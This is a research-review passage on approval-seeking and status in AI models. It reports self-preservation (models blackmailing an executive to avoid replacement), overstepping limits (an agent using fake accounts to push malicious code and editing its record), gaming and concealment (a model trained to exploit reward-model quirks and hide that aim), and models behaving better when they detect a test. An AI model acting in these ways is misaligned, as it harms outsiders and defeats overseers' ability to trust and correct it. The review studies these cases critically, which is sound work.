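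### A model trained to please a reward model

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, built a model to have the kind of aim that other researchers were looking for. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the method and repeat it with Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 odd preferences of reward models. The documents said that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, numbers with unnecessary decimal places and answers that end by recommending a film. They then trained the model on pairs of answers, favouring the answer in each pair that exploited more of these preferences.

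Sheshadri and colleagues left five preferences out of this second stage by removing every example in which one of them could have applied. The trained model also exploited those five more often, although it had never been rewarded for doing so, which means it had learned something more general than how to exploit specific preferences. They also found a pattern of internal activity that appeared both when the model exploited very different preferences and when it read the documents about them. This suggests that the behaviours share a mechanism, although the pattern isn't specific to reward models, since it also appears with chemistry and other technical subjects.

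The behaviour generalised worse when the researchers had the model copy only the high-scoring answers. Comparing good answers with bad ones may have made it clearer that the preferences themselves were what counted.

This shows that a model can learn to please one evaluator in general, which the narrow view gives reason to doubt. But the researchers had given the model documents describing the five untrained preferences, so it didn't have to discover them, and dozens of rewarded examples taught it to act on what it had read. The o3 result is better evidence that such an aim can arise unintentionally, because nobody had set out to train o3 to follow its grader.

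The model also learned to hide what it was doing. At first, another AI questioning it could often get it to admit that it was exploiting reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained it to resist such questions, and its admissions fell almost to zero. One of the 52 invented preferences was a strong dislike of answers that admit to flaws in training, so hiding the aim also pleased the reward model. The model is therefore useful for testing detection methods, but it isn't evidence that models trained to please will start hiding that aim on their own.

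Little of what this model did would have made people think better of it. For example, it put chocolate in a stew and answered a question about photosynthesis with a list of documentaries. It was doing what a scoring system rewarded, which happened to have little connection with human esteem.

### Do sycophancy and coercion come from one system?

Hryszko proposed in March 2026 that a model's flattery and threats come from the same system. In this account, RLHF rewards a model for going along with users, while training against disguised attacks rewards it for suspecting them. The user therefore becomes both a source of reward and a possible danger. According to Hryszko, the model normally appeases the user, but turns to coercion when appeasement can't remove a threat such as being shut down.

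Hryszko compares the models' behaviour to that of children whose caregivers both comfort and frighten them, and who switch between approaching the caregivers and defending themselves. He doesn't claim that models have feelings or form attachments. The title comes from Arthur C. Clarke's explanation that the computer HAL tried to kill its crew because it had received contradictory orders.

To test the idea, Hryszko gave four models the role of an AI called Alex that manages a company's email. Alex discovers that the chief executive is having an affair and that the company plans to replace Alex with another system. Some prompts added neutral facts about the company, while others described colleagues who trusted Alex, or colleagues who doubted AI and were about to review its performance. The table gives the share of 200 trials in which each model used blackmail or another form of coercion.

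| Model | Neutral | Trusted | Distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.5% | 19.0% | 37.5% |
| Grok-4 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini coerced people less than half as often when its colleagues trusted it, a difference much too large to be chance. The other models coerced so rarely that the experiment couldn't detect an effect on their behaviour, but their private reasoning did change. The share of trials in which Claude's reasoning discussed leverage or bargaining fell from 80% to 40% when colleagues trusted it, although it almost never coerced anyone in either case.

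In a second experiment with Gemini, trust reduced coercion from 42% to 20% when the model could reason privately before acting. Without private reasoning, coercion fell only from 42.4% to 35%, which could have been chance. Hryszko takes this to mean that a model needs a chance to reason before a friendly setting can override its usual response.

These results show that a description of Alex's relationship with its colleagues can affect how often Gemini coerces them. They don't show that coercion and sycophancy have a common source, because the experiment didn't measure sycophancy or vary the training that is supposed to cause both. If the theory is right, distrust should have increased coercion, but Gemini's rate was slightly lower with distrust than with neutral facts, a difference that could easily be chance.

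The results also have simpler explanations. Hryszko argues that a friendlier description should make little difference to a model that coerces people to protect its goals. But a model that has read that its colleagues value its judgment may reasonably think it is less likely to be replaced, or that it could object without blackmail. A model that imitates people would also treat friends better than strangers. The trust text changed more than the relationship, because it included an assurance that Alex was not being tested. Hryszko accepts that the standard explanation is simpler and accounts for much of the data.

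Denison and colleagues' experiment gives a more direct reason to suspect that flattery is linked to more serious misconduct, because the same models went from milder gaming to rewriting their rewards. But those models tampered with code and didn't threaten people. To test Hryszko's claim, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with different amounts of the training that teaches suspicion, then measure both flattery and blackmail in each.

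## Whether models seek standing of their own

A model can track its grader closely, or coerce the people around it, without caring what anyone thinks of it. The strongest claim about approval and ambition is that models come to want prestige for its own sake. Some of their behaviour looks like prestige-seeking. Models defer to a partner described as senior, and they describe themselves more attractively when they can tell that someone is testing them. In two incidents in 2026, AI agents also publicly pressured volunteers whose approval their work needed.

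### What would count as evidence

Flattery raises scores whether or not a model cares about being admired, so better evidence would be a model giving something up and gaining only standing in return. Suppose an agent has fixed a bug and can submit the fix either quickly and anonymously or more slowly under its own name. An agent that cares only about the bug will choose the quick way. If the agent regularly chooses the slow way, and nobody scores it for getting credit, it is giving up time to gain a reputation.

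An agent might also seek an audience that its task doesn't require. For example, after tidying a spreadsheet for the baker, it might post an account of how well it had done. Or it might protect its standing across conversations. If it once gave her a bad forecast, it might keep steering her away from the old file, even though the forecast no longer affects her work.

Any of these behaviours could have a more ordinary cause. The model may simply be imitating people, who sign their work, boast about it and defend their reputations. A developer may have told the agent to build a following, or a grader may reward it for getting credit. To rule out these explanations, researchers would have to examine the agent's instructions and training, then test whether the behaviour continued when a good reputation could no longer help it achieve anything else.

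### When a reputation pays

Reward can favour building a reputation only if the reputation later raises the agent's score. For that, the agent needs a lasting identity that people can recognise and an audience that remembers what it did. It also needs its own memory, or at least records it can consult, to keep its promises and know what people already think of it.

Suppose that admitting a mistake lowers an agent's approval by 0.3 today, but evaluators who recognise the agent later rate its work 0.05 higher because of the admission. If the agent faces evaluators 20 more times and they recognise it in a share r of those meetings, it gains 20 × 0.05 × r = r in later approval. Admitting the mistake therefore raises its total approval if evaluators recognise it more than 30% of the time. An agent that appears under a new name each time never regains the lost approval. It also has little reason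 to avoid a bad reputation, since it can leave one behind by changing its name.

r is zero when a model is trained on single prompts. It can be higher for a chatbot that remembers its users or an agent with a long-lived account on a public website. Even then, training rewards honesty only if it credits the later approval to the earlier admission.

The same conditions make an agent's motives harder to infer. When a good reputation helps, an agent that only wants to finish its work will also protect its reputation. One could test for a separate motive by training an agent where reputation was useful, then telling it that its account would close that night, so its reputation could no longer help it. If it still sacrificed some of the quality of its work to look good, it would be behaving like a person who wants esteem for its own sake.

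### Deference between models

Sociologists have long known that people defer to rank even when it is irrelevant to the task. In a 1972 experiment by Berger and colleagues, Air Force servicemen judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white, and deferred more often to a partner they believed was an officer. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) adapted this experiment for AI. Two models separately rated a film review from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Barkett then told each model about the other's standing, showed it both ratings and let it revise its own. A model counted as deferring if it moved its rating more than 0.01 towards its partner's.

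The table shows how often each model deferred, with about 500 pairs in each row. GPT-4.1 nano is the more capable of the two models.

| Models | Status labels | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | Senior and junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Senior and junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
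| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Junior and senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |

When both models were identical copies, the copy labeled junior deferred 35 percentage points more often than the one labeled senior. Barkett concludes that capability outweighed status when the models differed, because the stronger model did not defer noticeably more than the weaker one even when the weaker one was labeled senior. But with equal labels, the stronger model deferred almost as often as the weaker one, which we would not expect if models were deferring to greater ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo may just have ignored the labels, since it deferred between 74% and 78% of the time whatever they were.

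Barkett's measure of deference may also have raised the rates in mixed pairs. A model can move towards its partner only if their first ratings differ, and two copies of one model probably agree at the start more often than two different models. The labels still had a large effect on GPT-4.1 nano, which deferred half as often when the prompt called it senior as when the two were equals.

The result depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. In a pilot that mentioned only credentials and expertise, the gap between senior and junior was 6 points, which could have been chance. The 35-point gap appeared after Barkett added explicit roles and stated whose judgment took precedence. He suggests that the models treated this as an instruction about how to weigh two opinions, as a well-trained assistant should.

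Barkett warns that status-seeking could lead models to deceive people or compete with one another. His experiment did not test whether they would, because the models had no way to gain or lose rank. It measured how they respond to status, and a model may defer to higher status without seeking it. Letting the models win the senior role by giving less accurate ratings would have provided better evidence of whether they seek it.

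### Better answers under test

People describe themselves more favourably when they know someone is assessing them. Salecha and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models do this too. They gave models questions from a standard personality test and varied how many appeared at once, since a personality test is easier to recognise from twenty questions than from one. As the number rose, the models' answers moved towards traits that people tend to like, such as being outgoing and calm. GPT-4's answers shifted by about 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. Reversing the wording of the questions reduced the shift but did not remove it, so a tendency to agree with whatever a question says can't fully explain it.

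The models had nothing to gain from a good result, so the finding is a little more interesting than flattery that earns approval. But the same result could come from a habit learned where likeable answers did earn reward, or from imitating how people fill in questionnaires. The models also had no lasting identity that an impression could attach to.

More recently, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar problem where the stakes are higher. The researchers measured how often eight models tried to attack uninvolved outsiders during 100 simulated security exercises at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to them in 60% of runs, while its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and the later Opus 5.5 never did.

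The later models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility without being asked in only 2% of runs, but it identified the purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. If recognition explains it, the models are adjusting what an evaluator sees. They could do that without wanting admiration, either to avoid correction or because training taught them to be careful when a situation looks like a test.

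### Votes and followers

Votes and followers on a social network may not show whether an AI agent wants standing, even though the agent has a lasting name and a public there, which most chatbots lack. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted a lot of attention in early 2026, but 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes a huge amount of activity there as clearly human, from people pretending to be impressive AI systems. A boastful post on Moltbook may therefore show only that a person wanted attention. Even if an agent wrote it, its owner may have told it to be popular.

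El and Zou's models wrote their own social media posts, but training rewarded them for winning readers, and they had no accounts to build up.

A useful study would give agents the same kind of account and a job that doesn't depend on popularity, such as answering questions about a piece of software. Only half the agents would see how many votes their posts received. If those agents started writing whatever won votes and answered fewer questions correctly, votes would have influenced them at the expense of the job. Some agents might still take votes as a sign of good answers, so the researchers would also need to tell them that the votes were random.

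### Fake accounts and a software maintainer

The incident Christiano used as his main example in Toronto began as a routine test of hacking skills. AISI ran one security challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and some of the developers' safeguards off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and affected or targeted outsiders. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

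In the most serious run, the agent used fake accounts to press a maintainer to accept its malicious code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. According to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026), the agent also told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair".

The agent needed the maintainer's trust to get the code accepted, so defending itself also served the task, though out of context that reply sounds like someone protecting a good name. The agent also considered continuing under a new identity, which would have meant abandoning any standing the old one had. It left instructions that allowed other agents to reuse its accounts, and some later did. Someone who wanted esteem for its own sake would be unlikely to let others use their name, although a model might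 conceivably regard other agents as extensions of itself.

Those reused accounts do show that an agent can acquire a kind of memory from its surroundings. Separate runs shared no memory, but a public website kept the accounts and messages where the next agent could find them. If such accounts ever earned real trust, later agents could inherit it.

AISI concluded that the agent acted to complete its task and that deception was a by-product. In several runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the rule-breaking, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Järviniemi and colleagues also judged that the motive was probably to finish assigned work, though they said this was difficult to analyse.

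Their experiments give some support to that judgment. In the simulated exercises, an attack could include a stage of trying to influence a human reviewer, but it didn't have to. Some models delivered malicious code more often than they tried to influence a reviewer, so they evidently skipped that stage when they could get the code through without it, as we would expect if influence was only a means to an end.

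When the researchers replayed the original incident, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even after they added 16 pieces of information pointing to a real, unrelated maintainer. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 samples. This favours the task explanation, since changing the task usually stopped the model and adding information about the maintainer did not. It isn't proof, because a model that wanted influence but was wary of open disobedience might also have stopped.

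The model often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as fake. For instance, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the clearly invalid reasons all favoured the conclusion that let the model continue, and they call this a form of motivated reasoning. Such reasoning fits poorly with a desire for prestige, since a model that keeps concluding that its audience is simulated has little reason to want that audience's admiration.

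### An agent that criticised its reviewer

An earlier case looks more like a dispute over standing. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, also known as MJ Rathbun, proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The account replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, as Willison (2026) recorded at the time in *12th February 2026*. In the post, the account insisted that nothing was wrong with the code and complained of "gatekeeping", 404 Media reported.

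MJ Rathbun had a lasting name, its own website and readers who could remember what it wrote. It didn't need to write a blog post about the person who rejected its code to make a chart load faster, and the post defended its right to be taken seriously as well as the code. This incident is therefore the better candidate of the two for a case of an agent protecting its standing.

The incident still does not show that an agent wanted standing for itself. The account posted the link in reply to the rejection, where it might have pushed the maintainers to reconsider. Programmers have also published many angry complaints about projects that rejected their work, and a model could have copied their form.

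There is also some doubt about how much the agent decided alone, and 404 Media calls it an "alleged" AI agent. Soon afterwards, Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the account was still active and nobody had claimed it. Its operator later came forward anonymously, according to a follow-up reproduced on Longterm Wiki, and described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. Winning acceptance as a contributor was therefore part of its assignment. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, which makes it hard to connect the post to any one model's training. The operator left the agent running for six days after the post appeared and did not explain why.

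The post affected Shambaugh's reputation, whether or not it was meant to. The news site Ars Technica covered the dispute in an article that attributed invented quotations to him, apparently produced by another AI system. It later withdrew the article. Shambaugh had already wondered how an agent searching the internet would interpret the original accusations. People who review AI agents' work in public may have to consider that a rejection could leave a lasting, inaccurate record about them.
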